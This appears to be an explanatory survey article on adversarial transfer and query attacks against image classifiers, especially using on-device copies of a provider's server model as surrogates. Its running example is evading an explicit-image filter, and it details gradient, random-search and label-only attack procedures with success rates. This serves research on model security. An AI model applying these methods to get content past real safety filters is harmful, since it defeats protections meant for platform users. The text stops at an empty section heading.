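# Transfer and query attacks using models released to devices, and which defences stop which attack

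## What changes when a provider releases a small version of its server model?

Transfer attacks and query attacks are two ways to make a machine-learning model misclassify an input when the attacker cannot look inside the model. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts a misleading input on a model they hold (the surrogate) and sends the finished input to the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target a series of trial inputs and uses its answers to improve each new attempt. Companies often keep a large model on their servers and install a smaller version on customers' phones. Anyone with such a phone has a model closely related to the server model and can use it as the surrogate in either attack.

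A photo-hosting service might filter sexually explicit images with a large classifier on its servers (the server model), telling users only whether an upload went through. To save bandwidth and keep private photos off the network, the company might also ship a compressed copy of the filter inside its phone app (the released model). A user who wants to get a forbidden picture past the server can then extract the copy from the app and experiment on it without limit. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, December 2022) uses a nearly identical case as its motivation, and its experiments are the main measurement of how much the copy helps such a user.

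### Adversarial examples, gradients and access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) formalise this in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers. Let x be a picture, c(x) its true label, f the classifier, and δ the change (the perturbation) that the attacker adds. An untargeted attack succeeds when f(x + δ) ≠ c(x). A targeted attack succeeds only when f(x + δ) equals a specific wrong label that the attacker picked beforehand. The photo filter has only two labels, so the two goals are the same for it. Both kinds of attack must keep δ within a perturbation budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Hong and colleagues use the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and set ε to 8/255, so no value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

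Researchers use the budget as a proxy for changes a person would not notice, but real attackers need not keep to it. In the glossary of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The definition sets no limit on the size of the change, though the main text adds that the input should resemble the original. NIST also describes a case study in which attackers evaded a commercial phishing detector by cropping, masking and blurring images, without using optimisation. Someone trying to get past the photo filter may likewise accept a visibly grainy picture, so results under a fixed budget could understate what they can do.

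Attackers mostly use the input gradient to find a good δ. A classifier's loss grows as its output moves away from the correct label, and the input gradient lists how quickly the loss rises or falls when each pixel value increases a little. If the attacker repeatedly nudges each value in the direction that raises the loss, while staying inside the budget, the classifier often ends up assigning the picture to the wrong class. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's parameters. Without them, the attacker has to estimate it from the model's answers or use the gradient of a similar model.

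Hong and colleagues call access white-box when the attacker has the complete parameters, as with the released model, and black-box when the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, as with the server model. NIST reserves "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the training data, and calls an attacker who has the parameters but not the data gray-box. Under NIST's definition, the phone owner who extracts the filter but has never seen the photos it was trained on is a gray-box attacker. The difference matters little here, because a gradient attack on a given picture needs the parameters but not the training set.

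NIST defines black-box access as that of an attacker with minimal knowledge of the system, who may be able to query the model but knows nothing else about how the provider trained it. Once the provider releases a compressed copy, anyone who has it may know the server model's architecture and approximate parameters. The server still returns only answers, but "black-box" no longer fully describes what the attacker knows.

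### What each compression method keeps

Providers move models onto phones for privacy, speed and offline use, according to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI systems. The app then contains a model file, such as LiteRT's .tflite or Apple's .mlmodel, that encodes the network's structure and trained weights. The file has to be small, and the methods of making it small differ considerably in how much of the server model they preserve. Hong and colleagues tested six methods, two of which (hand-designed and machine-designed compact architectures) are equivalent for this purpose.

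Quantisation stores the same network at lower precision, rounding the parameters without removing any. One set-up reduces both the parameters and the intermediate values to 8 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and lets the phone use integer arithmetic. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) expresses the quantised model's output as the full model's output plus a small disturbance. It warns against treating that disturbance as a defence against people who try to copy a model by querying it.

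Pruning deletes connections. Hong and colleagues raised the share of deleted connections in steps of five percentage points until accuracy was more than 4% below the original, which left networks with about half their connections. The remaining connections keep the server model's values.

Knowledge distillation trains a new, smaller network (the student) to reproduce both the outputs of the large one (the teacher) and the correct labels. The student learns the teacher's behaviour, including how much probability the teacher gives to each wrong answer, but does not copy its parameters.

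A compact architecture trained from scratch shares even less with the server model. People designed MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet by hand, while an automated search produced NASNet. Hong and colleagues trained all three on the server model's training data, so each shares only the data and the task with the server model.

The last method, once-for-all, uses one large network trained so that smaller networks cut out of it work without further training. Three numbers describe each network: layers per unit, expansion ratio and kernel size. The full network is (4, 6, 7), and the smallest sub-network in the experiment is (2, 3, 3). A sub-network drops whole pieces of the server model but shares the parameters of the pieces it keeps.

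| Method | What the released model shares with the server model | New training? | Accuracy of released model (server model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Architecture and all parameters, rounded | No | 91.0% (91.0%) |
| Pruning | Architecture and about half the connections | No | 87.9% (91.0%) |
| Distillation | Outputs and training data | Yes | 81.8–87.9% (91.0%) |
| Compact architecture from scratch | Training data | Yes | 84.7–91.6% (91.0%) |
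| Once-for-all sub-network | Part of the architecture and its parameters | No | 70.6–77.0% (78.2%) |

The accuracies come from Hong and colleagues. The first four rows use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and a ResNet50 server model. The last row uses ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, so its figures can't be compared with the others. The methods that need no new training take little compute because they reuse the server model, and in the December 2022 experiments they also helped attackers most.

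### Two possible victims

A release can cause two different harms that are easily confused. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) distinguishes them. An attacker may use the compressed model to attack the uncompressed one, or the reverse. The paper adds that other compressed versions of the same model can also be attacked.

When the server model is the victim, the attacker sees a verdict on each upload and perhaps some confidence scores. Every trial is a query, which the provider can restrict by requiring a login, limiting the rate of uploads, returning only a label, or banning accounts that keep sending refused pictures. Query attacks face these restrictions at every step. Transfer attacks avoid them while the attacker prepares the picture, and contact the server only for the final upload. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the attacker in this setting as one who "issues zero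 queries to the target during attack generation".

When an attack targets the released model itself, it puts other users of the app at risk. For example, someone might craft an explicit picture that gets past the filter on the recipient's phone without involving the server. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this a cross-node attack in *Mind Your Boundaries*. They point out that it strongly favours the attacker because vendors usually give every user the same file, so extracting one copy gives white-box access to everyone's. Trials on the attacker's own phone use only computing time, and server rate limits don't apply to them.

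A determined phone owner can usually extract the model, but some phones can run all or part of it inside hardware that shields the parameters even from the owner. Suya and colleagues treat a model locked in such a secure enclave on the attacker's machine as a black box with unlimited queries. The owner cannot read its gradients but can query it as often as the hardware allows.

### The security game

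Hong and colleagues measure how much a release hurts the server model by comparing two games. In Game A, the provider trains the server model and lets the attacker query it. The attacker uses queries to alter an ordinary picture and wins if the server model misclassifies the result. The attack is scored by the number of queries it uses. Game B is the same except that the provider also builds a released model and gives it to the attacker. The target is still the server model, and only queries to the server count, so the attacker can use the released model without adding to the score.

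The vulnerability increase is then

Pr[attacker succeeds at Game B] − Pr[attacker succeeds at Game A].

Suppose an attacker gets 30 of 100 forbidden pictures past the filter without the app and 90 with it. The increase is then 0.6. The paper introduces the formula as a difference in queries, but it computes a difference in success rates. Hong and colleagues then choose success rate as their main measure and add the number of queries where success rates are comparable.

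That second measure matters because the probabilities depend heavily on how many queries the attacker may make. With unlimited queries, an attacker might win both games almost every time, so the increase would be close to zero even if the phone copy had cut the number of queries needed from thousands to a dozen. In the experiments, each attempt ends after 4,000 queries, so the success rates apply to attackers with that limit. A photo host that closes accounts after 50 refused uploads would want the same comparison at 50.

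As written, Game A gives the attacker only queries, but a capable attacker could also train a surrogate. Hong and colleagues argue elsewhere that a released model with entirely separate data, architecture and training code would give no advantage, since the attacker could have built it. That argument only works if the attacker in Game A is allowed to build it. Their experiments include two baselines, an attacker with no surrogate and an attacker with a freshly trained one. The second seems the fairer test of what the release adds, at least for attackers who can get suitable training data. For those who can't, the first is more accurate.

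### Why the provider only tries not to make things worse

In this game, the provider may change how it builds the released model but not how it trains the server model, on the grounds that no company would accept a worse server model for the sake of its phone app. The provider only has to ensure that the release leaves the attacker no better off than before, which is easier than making a model robust in absolute terms. Hong and colleagues justify this smaller demand by pointing out that, up to 2022, the best robust training methods greatly reduced accuracy, multiplied the computation by 100 to 1,000, or did not scale to the strongest models. The thought experiment about a wholly separate released model proves that a provider can meet the smaller demand.

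They reject that separate model as impractical because the provider would have to collect two datasets and maintain two training pipelines, and because a small model trained from scratch tends to be less accurate than one derived from a large model. Their own results support the second reason on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. MobileNetV2 trained from scratch was slightly more accurate than the server model on CIFAR-10, at 91.6%, but less accurate on ImageNet, at 70.8% against 75.3%.

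Because the aim is relative, a provider can do well by this standard and still run a filter that fails often. If attackers already beat the photo filter nearly every time, no release can raise their success rate much, so by the definition the release does no harm. Hong and colleagues accept this and say the game is only interesting when the server model is not trivial to fool.

### Where the cases fit among black-box attacks

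Suya and colleagues classify attacks along four dimensions, based on what the attacker has to work with. The first is whether the attacker can query the target interactively before sending the final input. The second is whether each answer contains the label alone, scores for the top few classes, or scores for every class. The third is how closely the attacker's auxiliary data matches the target's training data, and the fourth is whether there is enough of it to train a useful surrogate. Ready-made models form a sub-category, since an attacker who obtains a model trained on data like the target's gets the benefit of that data without having any examples. A provider that releases a small version of its server model gives attackers such a model, so someone with no explicit photos or labels can benefit indirectly from the provider's own training set.

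| Photo-filter case | Queries to the victim before the final input | Feedback | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server model, no release | As many as the provider tolerates | Accepted or refused | Their own data or surrogates, if any |
| Server model, transfer from released model | None | None | Released model |
| Server model, queries guided by released model | As many as the provider tolerates | Accepted or refused | Released model |
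| Released model in an enclave | Unlimited | Possibly all scores | Their own data or surrogates, if any |
| Released model, extracted | Unlimited | Everything, including gradients | The victim itself, so no longer a black-box case |

NIST divides query attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the label. It lists transfer as a separate method, in which the attacker typically trains a substitute model first. When a provider releases a small version of its server model, the attacker can skip that training and use the released model as the substitute.

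The third row of the table has been little studied. In the survey by Suya and colleagues, which covers work up to 2023, every attack that combines a ready-made surrogate with queries assumes that the target returns scores for all classes. Hong and colleagues assume the same for their main query attack, to give the attacker every advantage when testing a defence. The photo host in their own example answers only "accepted" or "refused", which reveals much less per query, so their headline query counts apply to a server that returns more information than that host does.

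## How does a transfer attack work, and why does an input made for one model fool another?

In a transfer attack on the photo filter, the phone owner crafts the photo using only the extracted copy, so Hong and colleagues count zero queries. Without feedback from the server model, they can't tell until the upload whether it makes the same mistake as the copy.

### Crafting the picture on the surrogate

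The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Write f̂ for the surrogate, x for the picture, y for its true label and ℒ for the loss. The altered picture is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℒ(f̂(x), y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero entry moves by the full ε, however little it affects the loss. With ε = 8/255, a value of 100 becomes either 92 or 108.

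Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℒ(f̂(xₜ), y)) ).

Here α is the step size. If a pixel value is more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest value within ε. Hong and colleagues used both methods with ε = 8/255, and ran PGD for ten steps of 2/255. Four steps in one direction bring a pixel value to the limit, so the other six can reverse values that first moved the wrong way. Some papers call nearly the same procedure iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM.

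Attackers usually do better by using the whole budget, even after they have fooled the surrogate. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, distinguish between the smallest change that crosses the surrogate's decision boundary and the change that makes the surrogate most confidently wrong within the budget. The second kind transfers better because the target's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place, so a picture that barely fools the surrogate may not fool the target.

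### Why the target's loss rises too

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer by treating the loss as linear for changes within the attacker's budget. Let g be the target's input gradient and ĝ the surrogate's. A small change δ to the input raises the target's loss by about δᵀg, the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by the matching entry of g. The attacker can't see g, so they choose the δ within the budget that maximises δᵀĝ instead.

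Suppose first that the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ (the ℓ2 norm). The best choice is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂, and the target's loss rises by

Δℓ = ε · ĝᵀg / ‖ĝ‖₂.

This is ε times the projection of the target's gradient on the surrogate's unit gradient. An attacker with white-box access to the target would step along g instead and gain ε‖g‖₂, the most that any step of that length can achieve. Dividing the first rise by the second gives

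ĝᵀg / (‖ĝ‖₂ ‖g‖₂),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, or gradient alignment. At a cosine of 1, the transferred attack is as good as the white-box one. At 0 it has no effect on the target, to a first approximation, and below 0 it makes the target's loss fall.

FGSM and PGD use the ℓ∞ budget, under which a transferred attack raises the target's loss by ε Σ sign(ĝᵢ)gᵢ and a white-box attack raises it by ε Σ |gᵢ|. For a picture with just three pixel values, a target gradient g = (3, −2, 1), a surrogate gradient ĝ = (2, −2, −1) and ε = 0.1, the attacker follows the surrogate's signs and changes the picture by (0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The target's loss rises by 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4. Following the target's own signs would have raised it by 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the transferred attack keeps two thirds of the white-box effect.

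The cosine between these gradients is about 0.80, which would be the exact ratio under the ℓ2 budget. Under the sign step, the ratio depends on which signs agree and how much the target's loss depends on those pixels. Here the surrogate's gradient has the wrong sign only at the pixel that affects the target's loss least. If the sign had been wrong only at the first pixel, the transferred rise would have been −0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.

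With a target gradient ten times smaller, the transferred rise falls to 0.04 and the white-box rise to 0.06, but the ratio is still two thirds. If the target changes its verdict once the loss has risen by 0.5, only the white-box attack succeeds with the original gradient, and neither attack succeeds with the smaller one. Alignment therefore measures what fraction of the white-box rise the transferred attack achieves, but not whether the white-box attack is strong enough to succeed.

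Real pictures have far more dimensions, so even modest alignment helps the attack. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's, a step along it would still raise the target's loss far more than a random step of the same length.

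### Gradient size and unstable surrogates

Besides alignment, Demontis and colleagues identify two factors that affect transfer. One is the size of the target's gradient, which limits how effective any attack can be, as in the example. Stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on complicated solutions during training, tends to shrink the gradient. Comparing gradient sizes only helps show which model is easier to fool if the models were trained with the same learning algorithm. In their tests, one logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool.

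The other factor is how much the surrogate's loss depends on the particular sample it was trained on. The paper measures this as the variance of the loss at a given input across surrogates trained on different samples from the same source. If the variance is high, an attack may reach a peak in the loss that exists only because of the surrogate's particular sample, and the target's loss probably has no peak there.

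They tested this on images of handwritten eights and nines. The target and surrogate each had 5,900 training images, with no overlap, and the attacker never queried the target, not even to label the surrogate's data. They trained a more regularised and a less regularised version of six kinds of classifier, from support vector machines to small neural networks. The more regularised versions were generally better surrogates, and were nearly as good when trained on only a fifth of the data. Gradient alignment correlated with the ratio between the target's error under the transferred attack and its error under a white-box attack, as expected from the derivation. Tests on Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to a program, gave broadly similar results.

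The variance matters most to an attacker who trains their own surrogate. An attacker with the released filter has a model that was derived from the server model or trained on the same data, so the two models may share many accidental peaks.

### Where linearity fails, and when extra steps help

The derivation holds for very small changes, or for models whose loss curves little. Deep networks at the usual budgets are often outside that range. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) measured the average length of the input gradient of a ResNet50 on ImageNet. It was 0.056 on unaltered pictures and 0.453 after a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, half that of Hong and colleagues. If the loss were linear, the gradient would have stayed the same. Demontis and colleagues mention earlier evasion results in which attacking a surrogate did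 more damage than attacking the target directly, which can't happen under the linear bound. They attribute this to smoother surrogates leading the attack to better peaks.

PGD deals with the curvature by recomputing the gradient, but only the surrogate's. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tracked I-FGSM across ten pairs of networks with the same VGG-19 architecture. After some initial steps, the gradients of surrogate and target pointed in increasingly different directions. The researchers traced this drift to two differences between the networks. The first is which neurons are active for the altered picture. The second is how wrong each network's prediction already is, since the attack optimises the picture against the surrogate and so worsens the surrogate's prediction faster than the target's. Replacing the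 surrogate's values with the target's for either factor improved transfer markedly. A real attacker couldn't do this without access to the target, but the experiment helps to identify the cause.

Taking more steps to craft a picture can overfit it to the surrogate, so that it fools other models less often. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested pictures crafted on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks. Replacing one FGSM step with ten smaller steps raised the success rate on the ResNet-50 itself from 49.2% to 99.6%, but lowered it from 54.6% to 36.5% on VGG-16, a network with a different architecture.

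FGSM's advantage may come partly from changing the picture more. It moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, whereas Wang and colleagues gave I-FGSM ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. A value that reverses direction for one of those ten steps finishes at only 80% of the budget, so I-FGSM makes less change overall. The drift that Li and colleagues observed suggests overfitting is real, but the benchmark figures alone can't separate its effect from that of the smaller change.

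The extra steps should help when the surrogate is a near-copy of the target. The ResNet-50 attacked with its own gradients is effectively a perfect copy, and its rate doubled. As long as the surrogate's and target's gradients stay aligned along the whole path, each further step that works against the surrogate also works against the target. A compressed version of the server model lies somewhere between a perfect copy and an unrelated network, and how it was made should determine whether PGD or FGSM works better with it as the surrogate.

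### Transfer between separately trained models

Alignment describes when an attack transfers, but not why separately trained networks should have similar gradients. Ma and colleagues favour an explanation based on features, in which networks trained for the same task all learn the patterns that people recognise, and each also picks up imperceptible patterns that depend on its architecture, random starting point and course of training. On this view, a perturbation transfers if it disrupts the shared patterns, but not if it exploits patterns specific to one network.

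Their measurements give an idea of how much is shared. They used only pictures that both models classified correctly and that a white-box attack could turn against either model, then ran 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Examples crafted on a ResNet50 fooled another ResNet50 61.5% of the time. They fooled DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, which are also convolutional networks, 50.6% and 43.5% of the time, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, 18.9% of the time. Examples crafted on ViT-B/16 fooled a ResNet50 19.7% of the time. So over a third of the attacks failed even between models with the same architecture and task, and about four in five failed between a ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

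Attackers can improve a surrogate before using it. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet50 for one pass through the training data so that its outputs resembled those of a smaller, separately trained ResNet18. Transfer to the other ResNet50 rose from 61.5% to 88.1%, and transfer to VGG-19 rose from 43.5% to 67.9%. The fine-tuned model had smaller gradients and flatter peaks, and the perturbations made on it differed mainly in coarse, low-frequency patterns, which earlier work links to features that people can see. These results fit the feature explanation, although Ma and colleagues say they have no theory of why the method works. Fine-tuning the surrogate to imitate ViT-B/16 instead lowered transfer to the other ResNet50 to 42.1%. The fine-tuning used the original training data, which the owner of a phone normally won't have.

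### Transfer to commercial services

The surrogates and targets in these experiments had far more in common than an outsider's surrogate has with a company's model. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tested transfer without that advantage by attacking the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). They trained surrogates on a subset of ImageNet with ten classes and about 500 pictures in each. They varied the architecture, depth, pretraining, treatment of the training data and attack algorithm, for a total of 180 combinations. They used each combination to alter the same 200 pictures, producing 36,000 adversarial examples for object recognition. They did the same for classifying the gender of faces.

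A commercial service returns several labels from its own vocabulary, each with a confidence score. For a picture of a baseball, it might return "sports" and "sphere". The researchers therefore listed by hand the labels that would count as correct for each class, and ignored any label below a confidence threshold (50% for Google and AWS, 10% for the other two). They counted an attack as successful if no correct label remained.

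| Service | Average misclassification, ResNet surrogates | Misclassification with selected random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The averages in the middle column are low compared with the laboratory figures, and they may still overstate the attacks' success, because the rate counts every altered picture that the service got wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway. According to the study's regression, Google's rate was about 18% even for the algorithms that make the smallest changes, which suggests that many of its errors had little to do with the attack. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these numbers, and all four companies may have changed their models since 2022.

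Explanations based on gradients don't easily account for the last column. For this attack, the researchers changed every pixel value by 0.1, up or down at random, and tried up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate. They computed no gradients, yet the attack beat the average of the gradient attacks on every service. This is partly because the average includes algorithms that deliberately keep the change small. The noise was also large, at over three times the 8/255 budget if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Still, the total size of the change (its ℓ2 norm) had a correlation above 0.8 with misclassification, compared with at most 0.41 for the largest change to any pixel. When the allowed change is this large, a transferred picture may fool the target partly because it is badly degraded.

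Otherwise, the services behaved much like laboratory models. FGSM raised misclassification about seven percentage points more than PGD, as expected with unrelated surrogates. Algorithms that look for the smallest successful change did worst, which is consistent with the advice to use the whole budget.

Choosing a surrogate was harder than the laboratory work suggested. Among VGG surrogates, the 16-layer version beat both shallower and deeper ones by about eight points, while the depth of a ResNet made no clear difference for object recognition. Mao and colleagues say this departs from the advice of Demontis and colleagues to use simple surrogates, but the two groups mean different things by "simple". Demontis and colleagues mostly varied regularisation, while Mao and colleagues varied the number of layers. A two-layer network like the one in the digit tests reached only about 15% accuracy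 on the ten-class task, so it would have been useless as a surrogate there.

Pretraining made the surrogates about five points more accurate. Inputs made on them became slightly worse at causing errors on the services, but slightly better at getting a service to give the same wrong answer as the surrogate. An attacker therefore can't choose a surrogate by accuracy alone, and Mao and colleagues doubt that any single notion of similarity predicts transfer to an unknown service. An attacker who has a released model avoids much of this guesswork, because they know it came from the same provider as the service and was built for the same task.

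### What newer attacks achieve

Later methods transfer much better than FGSM and PGD. Wang and colleagues ran every attack they tested under the same conditions. The untargeted attacks in the table below used 1,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and, by default, ten iterations for the iterative methods.

| Attack | What it adds | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
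|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step only | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | Repeated steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum from earlier steps | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | Gradients at neighbouring points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| MEF | A search for flat peaks | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
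| OPS | Random transformations and perturbations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

ViT and Swin are transformers, and the rest are convolutional networks. All the iterative attacks fool the surrogate almost every time, so the gains come from better transfer. The later methods mostly average the surrogate's gradient over previous steps, nearby pictures or transformed versions of the picture. Averaging plausibly cancels the parts of the gradient peculiar to the surrogate and keeps the parts that other networks share, which would explain why it reduces overfitting. However, several methods newer than VMI-FGSM did worse than it under equal conditions, and Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers.

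These rates probably overstate what a complete outsider could do, because the budget is twice that of Hong and colleagues, and the surrogate and targets are standard networks for the same ImageNet classes. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues more broadly that the popular way of evaluating transferable attacks relies on an assumption that violates the black-box setting. The shared task is realistic for an attacker with a released model, because the provider built the released model and the target for the same task.

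The newer attacks also raise the baseline for judging how much a released model helps an attacker. Hong and colleagues tested transfer in December 2022 with FGSM and PGD, which transfer poorly from unrelated surrogates, so a near-copy of the target had plenty of room to do better. If an attacker can download a public network and fool the target 95% of the time with MEF or OPS, a released model can add only a few points to the success rate. Such a high rate seems plausible against a server model that recognises everyday objects, but less so against a filter trained on private data. There the attacker may have no good public surrogate, and the low rates that Mao and colleagues found on commercial services may be a better guide. However, Mao's group tested none of the last four attacks in the table, so a well-equipped outsider's success rate today may be considerably higher.

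## How does a query attack work, and what does a surrogate add to it?

If a picture fools the surrogate but not the server model, the attacker can use a query attack to correct it. The method depends on whether the server returns confidence scores or only a label.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the photo host returned a confidence score with each verdict. The attacker could then compute the server model's loss f(x) for any picture x they submit, and work out the input gradient from how the loss changes. The simplest way is to raise and lower each pixel value in turn, which takes two queries per value. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has D = 3,072 values, so a single gradient would take 6,144 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

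The random gradient-free method (RGF), which Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, take as their starting point, changes all the values at once. The attacker draws q random directions u₁, …, u_q of length one, moves the picture a small distance σ along each, and records how much the loss changes. The estimated gradient is

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [ (f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x)) / σ ] · uᵢ.

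A direction that raises the loss steeply gets a large positive weight, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight. The attacker takes a PGD step using the estimate ĝ in place of the true gradient, then repeats from the new picture.

The three-pixel picture from the previous section had a true gradient of (3, −2, 1). With σ = 0.01, a move along (0.6, 0.8, 0) raises the loss by 0.002, and a move along (0.6, −0.8, 0) raises it by 0.034. Dividing each increase by σ gives weights of 0.2 and 3.4, and the average of the weighted directions is (1.08, −1.28, 0). After three queries, including one for the unaltered picture, the attacker has the correct signs of the gradient for the first two pixels and no information about the third.

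With thousands of pixel values, a few random directions cover very little of the space. Cheng and colleagues measure the quality of an estimate by its expected squared error after the best rescaling, since PGD uses only its direction. For uniformly random directions, their formula implies that the estimate captures a share q/(D + q − 1) of the gradient's squared length. The square root of that share works like a cosine, and the rest of this section calls it the effective cosine. For D = 3,072 and q = 10, it is √(10/3081), or about 0.057. To reach an effective cosine of 0.5, the attacker would need about 1,024 queries for every step. (Both figures are calculations from the formula, not measurements.)

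### Random search

Square Attack also uses scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, describes the version for the ℓ∞ budget. The attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting the colours up or down by ε. They then choose a square at a random position and shift each of its colour channels to either ε above or ε below the original. If this reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class in the server's scores, the attacker keeps the square. Otherwise they discard it and try another.

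Squares work well because convolutional networks react strongly to them. According to Suya and colleagues, random search tends to beat gradient estimation when the size of the change is capped, especially in the ℓ∞ norm, while gradient estimation is better for finding the smallest change that works. An attacker limited to a change of 8/255 would therefore often prefer Square Attack to plain RGF. This makes RGF a rather weak baseline for measuring what a surrogate adds.

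### Attacks that use only the label

The photo host in the example returns no scores. If it refuses a picture, it will almost certainly refuse a slightly altered copy too, so the attacker learns nothing from small random changes. They are useful only at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can turn "refused" into "accepted".

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, present an attack that works along this boundary:

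1. The attacker finds any altered version that the model gets wrong, for example by blending the original with more and more random noise.
2. They search between this version and the original, halving the interval each time, until they have a picture just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. They try many small random changes to that picture. Each change counts as +1 if the model still gets the picture wrong and −1 if it doesn't. The average of the changes, weighted by these signs, estimates the direction that leads away from the boundary most directly.
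4. They take a step in that direction, halving its length until the model gets the result wrong, then return to step 2.

The picture stays misclassified as it gets closer to the original. Step 3 uses 100 queries in the first round and more in later ones. Roughly half of these queries should be classified correctly, so an attack on the photo filter would generate hundreds of refused uploads.

On CIFAR-10, about 70% of the altered pictures were within 8/255 of the original after 1,000 queries. The earlier Boundary Attack, which discards unsuccessful changes instead of using the information from them, needed 20,000 queries to do as well. ImageNet was harder. For a ResNet-50, the median largest change to any pixel value was 0.057 (nearly 15/255) after 1,000 queries and 0.017 (a little over 4/255) after 5,000.

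Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the attack, with access to the true gradient, converges to a point where no small movement along the boundary brings the picture closer to the original. That point may lie outside the budget. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) states more broadly that known black-box attacks, both transfer and query, generally have no guarantee of success.

Attackers who see only labels are usually much less successful than those who see full scores. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only targeted attack succeeds 20% of the time after 10,000 queries, while targeted attacks with full scores almost always succeed. Partial scores are surprisingly hard to exploit. When Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a server that reveals only the top class and its score, it mostly did worse than a label-only attack that ignored the score.

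### P-RGF: adding a surrogate's gradient

RGF picks its directions at random, but an attacker with a surrogate already has a reasonable guess at the gradient. Cheng and colleagues use this guess as a transfer prior in P-RGF, their prior-guided version of RGF. Hong and colleagues chose P-RGF as their main query attack. Let v be the surrogate's input gradient at the current picture, scaled to length one. Each estimate takes four steps.

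The attacker needs to estimate α, the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. They query the target with the picture moved slightly along v, the direction of the surrogate's gradient, to measure how steeply the target's loss rises that way. Dividing this slope by the length of the target's gradient gives α. They estimate the length by measuring the slope along S random directions, averaging the squares, multiplying by D, the number of input dimensions, and taking the square root. Cheng and colleagues use S = 10 and repeat this only every ten PGD steps, because the length changes slowly. By calculation, an estimate from ten directions would typically be off by about a fifth, which is accurate enough to tell a useful surrogate from a useless one. If α is negative, the attacker reverses v, which they wouldn't know to do in a pure transfer attack.

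**Choose the weight.** A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the random directions lean towards v. The value that minimises the expected error is

- λ* = 0, if α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2);
- λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1), if α² lies between the two limits;
- λ* = 1, if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2).

If λ* is below 1, the attacker samples q directions biased towards v. To do this, they draw q random vectors, remove any part that lies along v, and rescale each to length one, giving vectors rᵢ. The directions are uᵢ = √λ* · v + √(1 − λ*) · rᵢ. Each uᵢ also has length one because v and rᵢ are perpendicular.

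The attacker estimates the gradient by querying the target along these directions and combining the outputs with the RGF formula. If λ* = 1, the attacker skips the sampling and uses v itself as the estimate.

At λ = 1/D, the method is equivalent to ordinary RGF. The weight λ falls to 0 when the surrogate's direction v is no better than a random one, because queries along v would be wasted. Otherwise, λ rises as v aligns more closely with the target model's gradient and falls as the number of queries q increases, because an attacker who can make more queries needs the surrogate less.

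### How well aligned must the surrogate be?

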